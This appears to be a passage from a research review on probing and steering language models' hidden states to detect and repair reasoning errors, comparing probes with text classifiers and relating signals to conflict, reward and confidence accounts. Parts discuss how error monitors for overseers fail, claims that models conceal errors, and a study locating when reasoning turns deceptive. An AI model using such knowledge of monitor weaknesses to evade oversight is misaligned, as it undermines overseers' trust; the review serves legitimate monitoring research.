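The critique vector nevertheless has a causal effect. Steering with it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy after planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and steering the opposite way lowered it to just above 50%. Steering with the vector also made all four models slightly better at finding errors in solutions they were given to check, by 1.8 to 2.5 points on one benchmark. Steering with the model's representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect. On ordinary benchmarks without planted errors, the critique vector changed 12 of 16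 scores by less than two points. It seems to help when the model can do the step correctly but would not check it without steering.

Other kinds of planted text are harder to recover from. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* that reasoning models could identify most rambling, irrelevant or misleading thoughts. When the researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' own reasoning, performance fell sharply, and the models tended to continue the irrelevant ones. So a model that can recognise a bad step can still fail to use that ability while reasoning.

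### When a readable signal is also a lever

Steering adds the same direction to a model's hidden states whatever the error is. That may be enough to make the model more likely to recheck its work, but most errors need a specific correction, which a single direction for "wrong" does not contain.

This could explain why some attempts failed completely. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven small models on trivia questions and corrected no wrong answers in any of 42 combinations of model and steering strength. Their probes were also weak (AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73), and steering is unlikely to supply a fact that a model never learned.

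*ChainSearch* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner negative result. The team trained a model with 3 million parameters on a puzzle that involves combining six numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, a player can reach 425 by multiplying 10 by 50 and subtracting 75. The labels are exact because a computer can check after every move whether the target is still reachable. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94.

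The researchers then steered the model with the probes' weights, with differences of means, and with directions optimised to make a correct answer more likely, at many positions and in many parts of the model. The best settings fixed 5 of 256 problems and caused errors on 3 or 4 others. A fixed direction should fail on this kind of task because escaping from a dead end takes a specific move that differs from puzzle to puzzle.

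Steering did somewhat better where the same change would fix every error. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen 2.5 7B descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. The model recognised 65 of 144 hazards. Under the strongest steering, it recognised 19 of the 79 it had missed, but missed 4 it had previously recognised. Three other methods, one of them tested on a different model, brought no net gain.

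A probe in the same study separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98, which the researchers interpret as near-perfect internal knowledge. The mix of cases may have inflated this score, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that only distinguished invented cases from real ones would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

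The most successful repair used a different direction for each error. In *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026), ordinary language models read a list that paired names with tasks, then some distracting text, and had to give the task for one name. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could often still read the right task from its hidden state. The repair worked as follows:

1. The probe reads a task from the hidden state.
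2. If it matches the model's answer, nothing happens.
3. If it differs, the researchers push the hidden state away from the average for the model's answer and towards the average for the task the probe has read.

Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 17 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 28), with gains ranging from less than 1 point to 43. Depending on the model, the repair fixed 10% to 67% of errors, whereas random pushes of the same size fixed 2% to 18%. The repair also spoiled 3% to 36% of the answers that had been right. In one model, even pushing the hidden state towards the known correct task fixed only 18% of errors, so the hidden state at that layer had a limited effect on the answer.

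*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) shows that directions can lose their benefit when averaged over different questions. The researchers copied hidden states from a model's written reasoning into a run in which it had to answer immediately, noted which ones led to the right answer, and used those to build a separate direction for each question. Applying each question's direction once before the answer raised the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. When the researchers instead averaged the directions within each task and applied the average, accuracy stayed at 46%. The 85% is not achievable in normal use, because building each direction required knowing the right answer.

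How researchers extract a direction also matters. Mehrafarin and Konstas point out that a probe's weights partly cancel noise, so they don't necessarily point along the difference between the two classes. Yuan and colleagues steered with probe weights, whereas the weekend project and the critique vector, which both changed the model's behavior, used differences of means from runs that differed mainly in one planted error. But differences of means also failed in the number puzzle.

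The evidence therefore doesn't show that error signals in general are diagnostic or that they are causal. Some can make a model check its work more readily, and a direction that contains the right answer can sometimes correct it. A monitor doesn't need a signal to do either, so the failed interventions don't count against using these signals for alarms. The failed difficulty control in the reasoning model is a more serious problem, because a monitor that responds mainly to difficulty would raise false alarms on hard problems and miss errors on easy ones.

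## What hidden states add to the written reasoning, and whether they locate the error

A probe may predict failure better than a text classifier does, but this doesn't mean that the hidden states contain something the text lacks. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, explains why. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so the text so far, including the prompt, fully determines its hidden states. In the pens example, anyone with the weights and the text up to "170" could recompute every hidden state at that token. In symbols:

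I(Y; A | O) = 0

Here O is everything an observer can see at that moment, A is the hidden state, and Y is what the monitor must predict, such as a wrong answer. The left side is the information that A gives about Y to someone who already knows O. It is zero because O determines A. Any rule that uses the hidden state is therefore also a rule that uses the text, since running the model on the text gives the hidden state.

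The argument assumes an observer with unlimited data and computing power. A real text classifier would have to learn to imitate billions of operations that the model has already carried out, whereas a probe reads their result. A probe can therefore be more accurate than any text classifier that is practical to train. Recording the activations it needs can also add little delay. When Gao did this for one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, a single request took no measurably longer. A probe does have extra information when the observer sees less than the model does, for example because part of the prompt is missing from the logs.

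### Claims of concealed knowledge

Yuan and colleagues based their conclusion that models conceal their errors partly on a probe that beat a simple text classifier by 0.20 in AUROC. The size of this gap depends on the text classifier as well as the model. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) compared several classifiers on the same text, the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning about logic puzzles. The classifiers had to predict whether the eventual answer would be right, and were tested only on attempts that had not yet stated one.

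| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.76 |
| Word frequencies | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.55 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.77 |

DeBERTa, a language model suited to classifying text, did about as well as the probe, so the probe's advantage over the word-frequency classifier doesn't show that the hidden states contain something absent from the text. DeBERTa's result was fragile, since it fell to 0.52 when Kirin labelled each attempt by its first final answer instead of its last. But DeBERTa again did about as well as the probe on a second, larger set of questions. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found no clear advantage for probes over word frequencies at tracking which files were locked during an agent's task.

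Some knowledge that seems hidden is already in the model's output scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a 0.6-billion-parameter model 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, though only half of the conclusions were valid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the gap between the model's own "YES" and "NO" logits did so with an AUROC of 0.89. The gap was larger for valid conclusions, so accepting "YES" only when the gap was large enough raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage over the logits was only 0.008.

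These were short yes-or-no judgements, so the result may not extend to long chains of thought. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, matched or beat the probes. Researchers who claim that a model conceals an error therefore need to specify from whom, because a person skimming the text can miss an error that a good text classifier would detect. A probe is useful to an overseer who has human readers but no such classifier.

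### Three kinds of failed attempt

Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with stronger baselines and tested whether the probes could find where an attempt fails. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each made 144,000 attempts at a set of 35,854 hard maths problems. The researchers divided each attempt into steps of at least 400 tokens.

The continuation value Vₜ is the probability that a new continuation, starting from the text through step t, ends with the right answer. The researchers estimated it by sampling 8 or 16 continuations at about 60% of the steps. The best reachable value is the highest continuation value at step t or at any later step of the same attempt:

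V*ₜ = max(Vₜ, Vₜ₊₁, …, V_T)

Here T is the last step. As the attempt goes on, V* can stay level or fall, but it can't rise.

Suppose a model has to solve 3 − 2(x − 4) = 5, whose solution is x = 3. The numbers below are invented, and real reasoning steps are much longer.

| Step | What the model does | V | V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has only the problem | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 | Plans to expand the bracket | 0.63 | 0.75 |
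| 2 | Starts guessing values of x and gets lost | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 3 | Drops the guesses and returns to the plan | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Expands −2(x − 4) as −2x − 8 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | Concludes that x = −5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Step 4, which contains the sign error, is the fatal step (the paper calls it the PIT step), meaning the first at which V* is 0.1 or less. Step 2 is not fatal, although none of the continuations sampled there succeeded, because this attempt later returned to a promising line of reasoning. The algebra in step 5 follows correctly from step 4, even though the attempt is already lost.

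Subhnil and colleagues sorted every wrong attempt into one of three types:

- In a capability gap, V* is 0.1 or less from the start.
- In an attempt with a fatal step, V* falls to 0.1 or less partway through.
- In a near miss, V* stays above 0.1 to the end, but the answer is still wrong.

For the 8-billion-parameter model, about 53% of wrong attempts were capability gaps, 38% had a fatal step and 9% were near misses. The term "capability gap" overstates the evidence, which is only that almost no sampled continuation succeeded. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (Islah, Abbes and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates bad luck in sampling from failures that persist however often the model tries, using statistics from several failed attempts rather than their text.

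### Which failures the probe misses

The main probe in the study by Subhnil and colleagues learned to predict whether the final answer was right. At the end of an attempt, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A text classifier with eleven features reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Its features included how often the model checked its work or backtracked and where the final answer appeared. The difference is statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for crediting the hidden states. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised AUROC by about 0.04 over the text features alone, so the probe detected something that those eleven features missed, though a stronger text classifier might have detected it too.

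The researchers counted a wrong attempt as missed if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Type of failure | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Fatal step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The high miss rates partly reflect the 50% cutoff. Only about 17% of the larger model's attempts were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe will give most attempts a good chance of being right. The difference between the types of failure is more informative, because the probe missed fatal-step attempts, which were beyond recovery, more often than near misses. After the researchers adjusted for the starting value of V*, the attempt's length, the position of the answer and the problem's difficulty, a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained for the larger model. For the smaller model, the gap was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum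 they had set for an effect to count.

Probes can evidently rank fatal-step attempts either above or below near misses from the same hidden states, so the main probe's higher scores for fatal-step attempts do not show that the model itself is more confident after a fatal step. In pairs made up of one fatal-step attempt and one near miss from the larger model, the main probe scored the fatal-step attempt higher 76% of the time. A second probe, which read the same layers but was trained partly on the success rates of sampled continuations, did so 40% of the time. The second probe's training probably explains why it more often scored the near miss higher, because a near miss by definition still has a fair continuation value at the last step sampled. However, the two probes also differed in other aspects of their design, so the study could not isolate the effect of the labels.

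One classifier did meet the required margin for the larger model. It distinguished problems labelled as capability gaps from problems labelled as having a fatal step with an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline without hidden states. Its input was a very wide, sparse re-encoding of activity in six layers. The same classifier on those layers' ordinary hidden states reached only 0.65. The classifier needs a finished attempt that is known to be wrong, so it could help someone decide whether another attempt is worthwhile, but it can't give a warning while the model runs.

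### Searching for the fatal step

Fatal steps usually come late, at a median of 70% through the smaller model's attempts and 75% through the larger model's. A rule that ignores the content and always picks the same fraction of the attempt's length can therefore locate them fairly well. Subhnil and colleagues fitted that fraction on separate problems and counted a prediction as a hit if it fell within two steps of the fatal one.

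For the smaller model, the length rule scored 47% and a probe trained specifically to find fatal steps averaged 45% to 46%. The probe did not beat the rule in any of 10 training runs, even though it could read the whole finished attempt. Averaging five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setting (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0), but gave no clear gain under the other. The only kind of probe tested on the larger model scored 43%, against 50% for the rule.

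Even a hit is imprecise. Two steps either side of a prediction make a stretch of five steps, or at least 2,000 tokens.

The main probe reacted slightly to fatal steps. In the larger model, its predicted chance of a right answer was 3.5 percentage points lower at the fatal step than elsewhere in the attempt. Most of this drop came from the fatal step's position. Compared with steps at a similar point in the same attempt, the drop was only half a percentage point (95% interval 0.4 to 0.6). The smaller model showed no detectable drop in the position-matched comparison, but that comparison had about a tenth as many attempts as the larger model's. A half-point drop is far too small to identify the fatal step in any single attempt, even if it can be measured reliably over thousands of them.

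These results concern particular probes, and the data have two flaws. Because of an alignment error, the researchers read each hidden state up to 512 tokens too early, and in about half of the attempts the reading for the final step came from an earlier step. The labels are also noisy because each value is based on at most 16 continuations. The researchers think this noise matters more than the alignment error. Still, averaging probes gave a small gain, which suggests that the hidden states contain some information about the fatal step beyond what the attempt's length provides.

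### Fatal steps and invalid steps

A live probe faces a further difficulty, because whether a step is fatal can depend on what happens later. Suppose 1 in 20 continuations after the sign error would correct it. One attempt corrects it, returns to a continuation value of 0.8, and then fails because of an unrelated slip, which makes the slip the fatal step. Another attempt has exactly the same text through the sign error but never corrects it, so the sign error is fatal. The hidden states at the sign error are identical in both attempts, and no probe that uses only the text and hidden states up to that point can classify both correctly.

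Subhnil and colleagues prove more generally that a live probe can recover V* exactly only where the text so far already determines it. They didn't measure how often the text leaves V* undetermined. This limit can't explain why their specialised probe failed, because they ran that probe on finished attempts.

A live probe could be trained to estimate the continuation value V, which depends only on the text so far. The researchers trained a probe to estimate V, but that probe was not live, because it also had access to later steps of the attempt. Even with that advantage, its average error for the smaller model was 0.12, compared with 0.10 for always guessing zero. The comparison slightly favors guessing zero, which gives a low average error when most of the values are close to zero, but the probe clearly did not estimate an attempt's prospects accurately.

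An invalid step, such as writing −2(x − 4) as −2x − 8, is invalid whether or not the model later notices. Probes have done better at detecting invalid steps, at least in simple settings. For example, the arithmetic detectors of Sun and colleagues were 80% to 90% accurate on the steps of written solutions when they read the final layers. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) used the path of the hidden states to find the first wrong step in a solution. Their method beat several others on data like its training data, but the version that could run without labels did not transfer reliably to other models and datasets.

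Checking for invalid steps is not a reliable way to find the step that made an attempt fail, because a model can recover from an invalid step, and a failed attempt may contain no false statement that a checker could find. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) found a locatable false equation in only 32.9% of the failures it examined, and in about half of those the false equation was the first step. To find when an outcome became likely, researchers can sample continuations instead. *The Point of No Return* (2026) does this for deception, searching for the earliest sentence after which more than half of the continuations end deceptively. Sampling takes much more compute than running a probe.

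### Controls for difficulty, length and format

A probe can reach a high AUROC from problem difficulty alone. Suppose a model attempts an easy problem ten times and gets 9 right, then attempts a hard one ten times and gets 1 right. The probe gives every attempt at the easy problem the same high score and every attempt at the hard one the same low score. Pairing each of the 10 right attempts with each of the 10 wrong ones makes 100 pairs. The right attempt has the higher score in 81 pairs, the scores are tied in 18, and the wrong attempt has the higher score in 1. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of 0.90, although the probe uses no information about how any particular attempt is going.

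Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, separates the two sources of success:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within problems + (1 − λ) × AUROC between problems

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.18 and the AUROC within problems is exactly 0.5. Many studies use one attempt per problem, which makes λ zero, so their AUROC alone can't show that a probe detects anything about the attempt.

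The effect is large in real data. Bulut scored each of 192,315 attempts by DeepSeek-R1 only by how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded, and got an AUROC of 0.87. In a smaller distilled model, a probe on the first four tokens of reasoning reached 0.85 across problems. Within the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong attempts, the same probe reached only 0.50. A probe trained specifically for comparisons within problems reached at most 0.56. These tests covered only the first 512 tokens, so they don't show whether a clearer signal appears later, once the model has made a mistake.

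Even comparing attempts at the same problem can mislead. On the logic puzzles, Kirin's probe scored the right attempt above the wrong one in 74% of 73 such pairs. In a follow-up on all 237 pairs, it did so 76% of the time when the wrong attempt answered first, but 52% of the time otherwise, which is close to chance. The probe may have been detecting early answers rather than errors, though that would still be useful if answering early leads to errors. On school maths problems, the same test gave 53%, which is consistent with chance.

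A probe that seems to detect correctness or a type of reasoning can also be detecting length or format. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that distinguished three types of reasoning with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to chance when they removed the effects of question source, number of answer options and response length. To control for position, Mehrafarin and Konstas also trained probes on labels shuffled among hidden states at the same point in the reasoning. A probe that had learned only which positions tend to succeed would do no better than these, but their probes trained on the correct labels scored 0.26 to 0.28 higher in AUROC on average.

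Researchers also need to keep all attempts at a problem on the same side of the split between training and test data. When Subhnil and colleagues split by attempt instead, 97.6% of the test attempts shared a problem with the training data. The AUROC hardly changed, but the smaller model's adjusted gap in miss rates between fatal-step attempts and near misses rose from 3.7 to 8.5 points, which would have put it above the researchers' threshold for an effect.

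A text baseline should use the same text as the probe, up to the same cut-off point, and be as strong as the researchers can make it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) adds that a probe should beat a classifier given only features of the question. Kirin found that 56% of the answers in one dataset stated the correct conclusion before the line marked as the final answer, so a probe applied up to that line could be checking an answer instead of predicting one.

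Finally, tests should use the model's own errors. Planted errors have exact labels and known positions, but models recover from them without acknowledging them much more often than they do with their own mistakes. Training on planted errors also may not carry over to the model's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained three small models on multiplication and sudoku solutions, a fifth of which contained planted errors followed by corrections. Although the planted errors imitated the models' typical mistakes, the training failed to produce self-correction.

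## Conflict, value or confidence: which account the model signals resemble

Controls for difficulty and length can show that a probe detects something about the reasoning itself, but not what it detects. The main accounts of the ERN suggest that hidden states might reflect competition between answers, a fall in the chance of success, or a separate judgement that the answer is wrong. A signal at "170" in the pens example would fit all three, because 170 competes with 180, makes a right answer less likely, and is wrong.

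### Competition between answers

The conflict account requires two answers to be active at once. It also requires a mechanism that measures how strongly they compete and changes the processing that follows.

Competition between possible answers, by itself, is easy to find. The model in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* passes its hidden state through the same four layers up to 30 times. Because it was trained to stop after any number of passes, researchers can read its exact answer probabilities after each one. When asked how to classify starfish, it first gave all four options similar probabilities, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". Across 260 questions, this exploration took 54% more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When none of the options was correct, the probabilities stayed spread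 out for all 30 passes.

The starfish case resembles a flanker trial, with "fish" acting as the flankers. However, two answers can compete until one wins without anything measuring the competition, and the study did not test for such a monitor.

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with a false suggestion, such as a claim attributed to Encyclopaedia Britannica that the capital of France is New York. The models wrote out their reasoning and then answered. To measure how strongly "Paris" and "New York" figured in the reasoning, the researchers copied each hidden state into a separate run of the same model, where it replaced a word in a neutral request for a description. If the description mentioned Paris, the hidden state counted as encoding Paris.

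The dominance of an answer at one token position, φ, is the share of layers that encode it. Averaged over the whole reasoning, the difference between the two answers' dominance predicted the model's final answer in 90% of cases. Counting how often the reasoning mentioned each answer predicted it in 73%. Conflict at one position is:

c = φ₁ × φ₂ × (1 − |φ₁ − φ₂|)

The conflict score is the product of two activations, as in the brain model of conflict, multiplied by a factor that lowers the score when one answer is much stronger than the other. For the activations used earlier to illustrate an error, 0.7 and 0.6, the score is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.378. For those used to illustrate a correct response, 0.9 and 0.05, it is about 0.007.

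Some prompts also told the model what to do if its own knowledge disagreed with the user's claim. The table compares how often two models adopted the false suggestion in the third of cases with the least conflict and the third with the most.

| Model | Instruction | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trust the user | 39% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Trust your own knowledge | 11% | 7% |
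| Qwen3-4B | Trust the user | 28% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B | Trust your own knowledge | 35% | 30% |

Both models followed the instruction more often when conflict was high, which is roughly what the conflict account predicts, since conflict should increase attention to the task. The evidence for Llama is modest (p = 0.039 for the difference between the two instructions) but was stronger when the researchers compared the same questions under both (p = 0.003).

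Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested whether conflict causes the change by taking cases in which Llama had given the true answer and adding hidden states encoding both answers to its reasoning. This flipped 10.3% of answers when the instruction favoured the false one and 1.4% when it favoured the true one. The researchers argue that the model adjusts how closely it follows the instruction in response to conflict. Another explanation is that a true answer given against instructions is already less stable, so almost any disturbance would flip it more often. Adding an unrelated hidden state under both instructions would test this.

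Even if the researchers are right, this signal differs from the ERN in timing. It comes from competition before the model commits to an answer, averaged over the whole reasoning, whereas the conflict account attributes the ERN to competition just after a wrong response.

### Interference tasks

Tasks that psychologists use to produce conflict also produce errors in language models. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks and compared the results with published human data. In the Stroop task, the model had to report a colour named in the text and ignore a conflicting word.

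| Task | Extra errors under conflict, people | Extra errors under conflict, models |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop | 5.1 points | 37.1 points |
| Flanker | 5.9 points | 12.5 points |

Models answered with the distracting word on 37.6% of conflicting Stroop trials, versus 4.2% for people. The Stroop gap between models and people was only 4.3 points for the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, and its interval included zero. The overall flanker gap was also uncertain (95% interval −0.6 to 13.7 points), but it was clear among the 18 models that performed above chance on the easy trials.

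*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) found similar interference when a prompt overrode a word's usual meaning, for example with a glossary or the rules of a game. The interference occurred in 70% of cases where the conflict involved an antonym and 92% of cases where the conflict was arbitrary.

These results show that familiar associations can override an instruction, but they are weak evidence for conflict monitoring. A model that measured conflict and responded with more control should make fewer such errors. The tasks also lack the time pressure that leads people to make errors, because a model has no deadline and reads the whole display before it answers.

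### Signs of conflict in reasoning models

The evidence from reasoning models is thinner. Cheng and colleagues calculated the entropy of sentences in which a model proposed an answer. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, so strong competition should raise it. They found no significant relationship between entropy and whether the model kept the answer or went on reasoning. This is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the conflict account, because entropy over a whole sentence combines uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about wording, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore". A better test would measure competition between the answers alone.

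Models can also detect a conflict with the evidence and then fail to revise effectively, as *AhaPro* (2026) found for some models solving rebus puzzles. When the researchers removed the earlier reasoning but kept the puzzle and the conflicting evidence, two Qwen models kept their wrong answers 32 and 39 percentage points less often. But they gave the right answer only slightly more often, and changed more right answers to wrong ones. The earlier reasoning seems to make a model keep its answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

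### A fall in the chance of success

The reward account carries over to reasoning more directly. Before the final answer there is no reward, so with no discounting (γ = 1) the reward prediction error is just the change in the continuation value V:

δₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

In the earlier algebra example, V went from 0.50 to 0.63, 0.00, 0.75, 0.00 and 0.00, so the prediction errors are +0.13, −0.63, +0.75, −0.75 and 0. The sign error produces the largest fall, 0.75. But V falls nearly as much, by 0.63, when the model starts guessing values of x, although it has not written anything false. V does not fall at the last step, where the attempt ends in a wrong answer.

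If V is the true probability of success, then before a step its expected change is zero, because V already accounts for any foreseeable fall. A monitor based on prediction errors can therefore detect a bad step only after the model has written it. The signal would also be very weak in the capability gaps that Subhnil and colleagues described, where V starts so low that it can barely fall, however many mistakes the model makes.

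In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for V and δ in hidden states. They estimated V at the end of each paragraph by sampling continuations, calculated δ, and trained probes to predict each quantity. When they discarded the inputs with the smallest weights, less than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state were enough to predict almost as well as all of them. They call the numbers that predict V "value neurons" and those that predict δ "dopamine neurons". In one published example, a dopamine neuron's activity dropped at the point where a confident model made a logical mistake.

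Setting the top 1% of value neurons in a single early layer to zero cut average accuracy on maths problems from 75% to 20%, while removing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference. Removing value neurons from one layer hardly affected factual recall. Xu and colleagues call the causal evidence preliminary, partly because some of the chosen neurons may be among the most active in the model, and removing those could do damage whatever they represent.

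Before the model began its answer, the value neurons predicted success only modestly, with an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. The dopamine probe's test was easier than live monitoring, because the researchers trained and evaluated it only on paragraphs where the chance of success changed by more than 0.3. A live monitor would also have to avoid false alarms on paragraphs where little changes. The easier test may be why the dopamine probe's result looks so much better than the half-point dip that Subhnil and colleagues' probe showed at fatal steps, although the two studies also used different models and problems.

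The value axis of Jiang and colleagues, which dropped just before backtracking, is further evidence that models represent something like V. However, a low value and a fall in value are different signals, because after a fatal step V stays low while δ returns to zero at the next step.

### Learning from the signal

In the reward account of the ERN, the prediction error serves to improve later choices. Xu and colleagues instead used their dopamine probe to choose each next paragraph from four candidates. A program generated the candidates and kept the one the probe scored highest. Average accuracy rose to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for a random choice among the four and 67.3% for asking the model how likely each candidate was to be right. This selection happened outside the model and left its weights unchanged from one problem to the next.

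*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) describes the nearest thing to learning at run time. Llama 3 70B played a simple game, choosing left or right twice before receiving a reward. Each run had 30 rounds, with all earlier choices and rewards in the prompt, and the model often found the best strategy. The researchers split its hidden states into features and found one whose activity correlated with the prediction errors of a standard learning algorithm (r = 0.58). Switching off that feature made the model play worse and less like the algorithm.

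This matches the reward account better than a "dopamine neuron" that only predicts δ does, because the signal contributes to later choices. But the game supplied the rewards, whereas a model reasoning about a maths problem gets no outside reward between steps and would have to generate its own signal that something had gone wrong. What Llama learned also lasted only as long as the prompt.

Lasting change happens during training, when an external algorithm uses rewards to adjust the model's weights. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) analyses this in a simplified setting where reasoning means finding a path through a graph. Training by reward lets the model learn from its own failed paths how to backtrack efficiently. If it is instead trained to imitate the shortest correct paths, it may not learn to backtrack, and its searches can become exponentially long. The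 evidence from models does not show a model registering its own mistake on one problem and then, without any outside reward, handling the next one better.

### A separate judgement after the answer

Kumaran and colleagues ran the most direct test of the confidence account. Gemma 3 27B, which is not a reasoning model, answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most probable next token, and stated its confidence. The researchers then showed it each question with its own answer and asked whether that answer was correct and for another answer. Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Random variation could not explain the gain, because the first answer was already the model's most probable one.

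The model approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it approved. In both cases, about a third of the changes led to the right answer.

The key measurement used the model's hidden state at the newline right after the answer. At that position the model can use the whole question and answer, but not the later request to check the answer. The researchers compared a probe of this state with the best predictor they could build from the model's outputs, such as its stated confidence and token probabilities.

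| Prediction, among wrong answers only | Best predictor from outputs (AUROC) | Probe at the newline (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will reject its answer | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether a changed answer will be right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

In another analysis in the paper, the probe scored 0.892 on the first task and stated confidence alone scored 0.737, a smaller but still clear gap. The probabilities of the answer's own tokens did no better than chance (0.481), as a second-order account predicts.

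The 0.958 measures how well the probe predicted the model's verdict on answers that were all wrong, not how well it detected errors. The model went on to approve 68% of these answers, and the probe would therefore give low error scores to most of those it approved, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch. A probe that predicts upcoming backtracking has the same weakness.

The second row is more surprising, because it suggests that the hidden state contains some information about whether the model knows a better answer. The effect was small in Gemma. It was larger in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.774, compared with 0.568 for the outputs), and the score reached 0.862 in Gemma on a different task, judging how one sentence relates to another. However, the direction that predicted successful changes differed between tasks, so a probe for correctability would probably need retraining for every new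 kind of problem.

### Whether the judgement has an effect

Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the signal. They replaced the answer's tokens with averaged values and measured how well the model could still tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The measure, d′, which is 0 when the model approves both kinds equally often, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original hidden state only at the newline, at layer 30, raised d′ to 0.89, which recovered about 74% of the loss. Restoring it at the answer's last token, at an earlier layer, recovered nearly all of the loss.

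A probe could also read the verdict from two positions that follow the newline, but these positions recovered nothing, so they may hold copies of the verdict that the model does not use.

Removing only the signal at the newline had no effect. Removing the signals at both the newline and the last answer token did more damage in the middle layers than removing only the one at the last answer token. The judgement therefore seems to exist in both places, and the signal at the newline is sufficient but not necessary.

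The judgement is only partly independent of the process that chose the answer, because both depend on the same weights. If the model has learned a false fact, that fact can both supply the answer and confirm it. This may be why Gemma approved so many of its own errors. It was better at judging wrong answers that the researchers supplied, even plausible ones (d′ of 2.57, compared with 1.67 for its own answers), though these may also have been easier to reject. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested similarly wrote words of correction in response to other people's errors but rarely after the same kinds of error in their own text.

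### From judgement to backtracking

Kumaran and colleagues hypothesise that reasoning models have learned to act on this signal. On this view, ordinary models already evaluate each answer they give, and reasoning training teaches them to backtrack when they evaluate an intermediate result as bad. This hypothesis fits well with the finding that base models contain a direction that causes backtracking only after further training.

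Kou and colleagues provide partial support. During reinforcement learning, the model's use of words such as "wait" became more sensitive to planted errors, with d′ rising from 0.57 to 1.09, but a smaller share of those words led to a revision. Inserting "Wait" after a correct step did not make models change their results more often than inserting "Next" did. If training taught the model to act on an error signal, the model often just produced the word without revising anything.

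None of these experiments measured the newline signal inside a chain of thought. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to find the same signal after an intermediate result in a reasoning model and show that weakening it reduces backtracking after errors.

Cheng and colleagues come closest, with a study of answer proposals, the sentences in which a model reaches an answer and could stop. The three models they studied averaged about eight proposals per trace, though most traces contained only one distinct answer. The researchers asked what determines whether a model stops or continues.

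They inserted a request for a confidence rating after each proposal and took the difference between the average hidden states for high and low ratings as a confidence direction. For comparison, they built a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. They then steered the model with each direction.

| Effect of steering | Confidence direction | Commitment direction |
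|---|---|---|
| Range in the probability that the next word opens a backtrack | 0.59 to 0.74 | 0.56 to 0.81 |
| Range in stated confidence (scale of 0 to 9) | 4.3 to 6.1 points | 0.6 to 1.2 points |

The range is the difference between steering up and steering down, and each cell gives the lowest and highest values across the three models. The confidence direction controlled backtracking about as well as the commitment direction did, but the commitment direction had little effect on confidence. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03.

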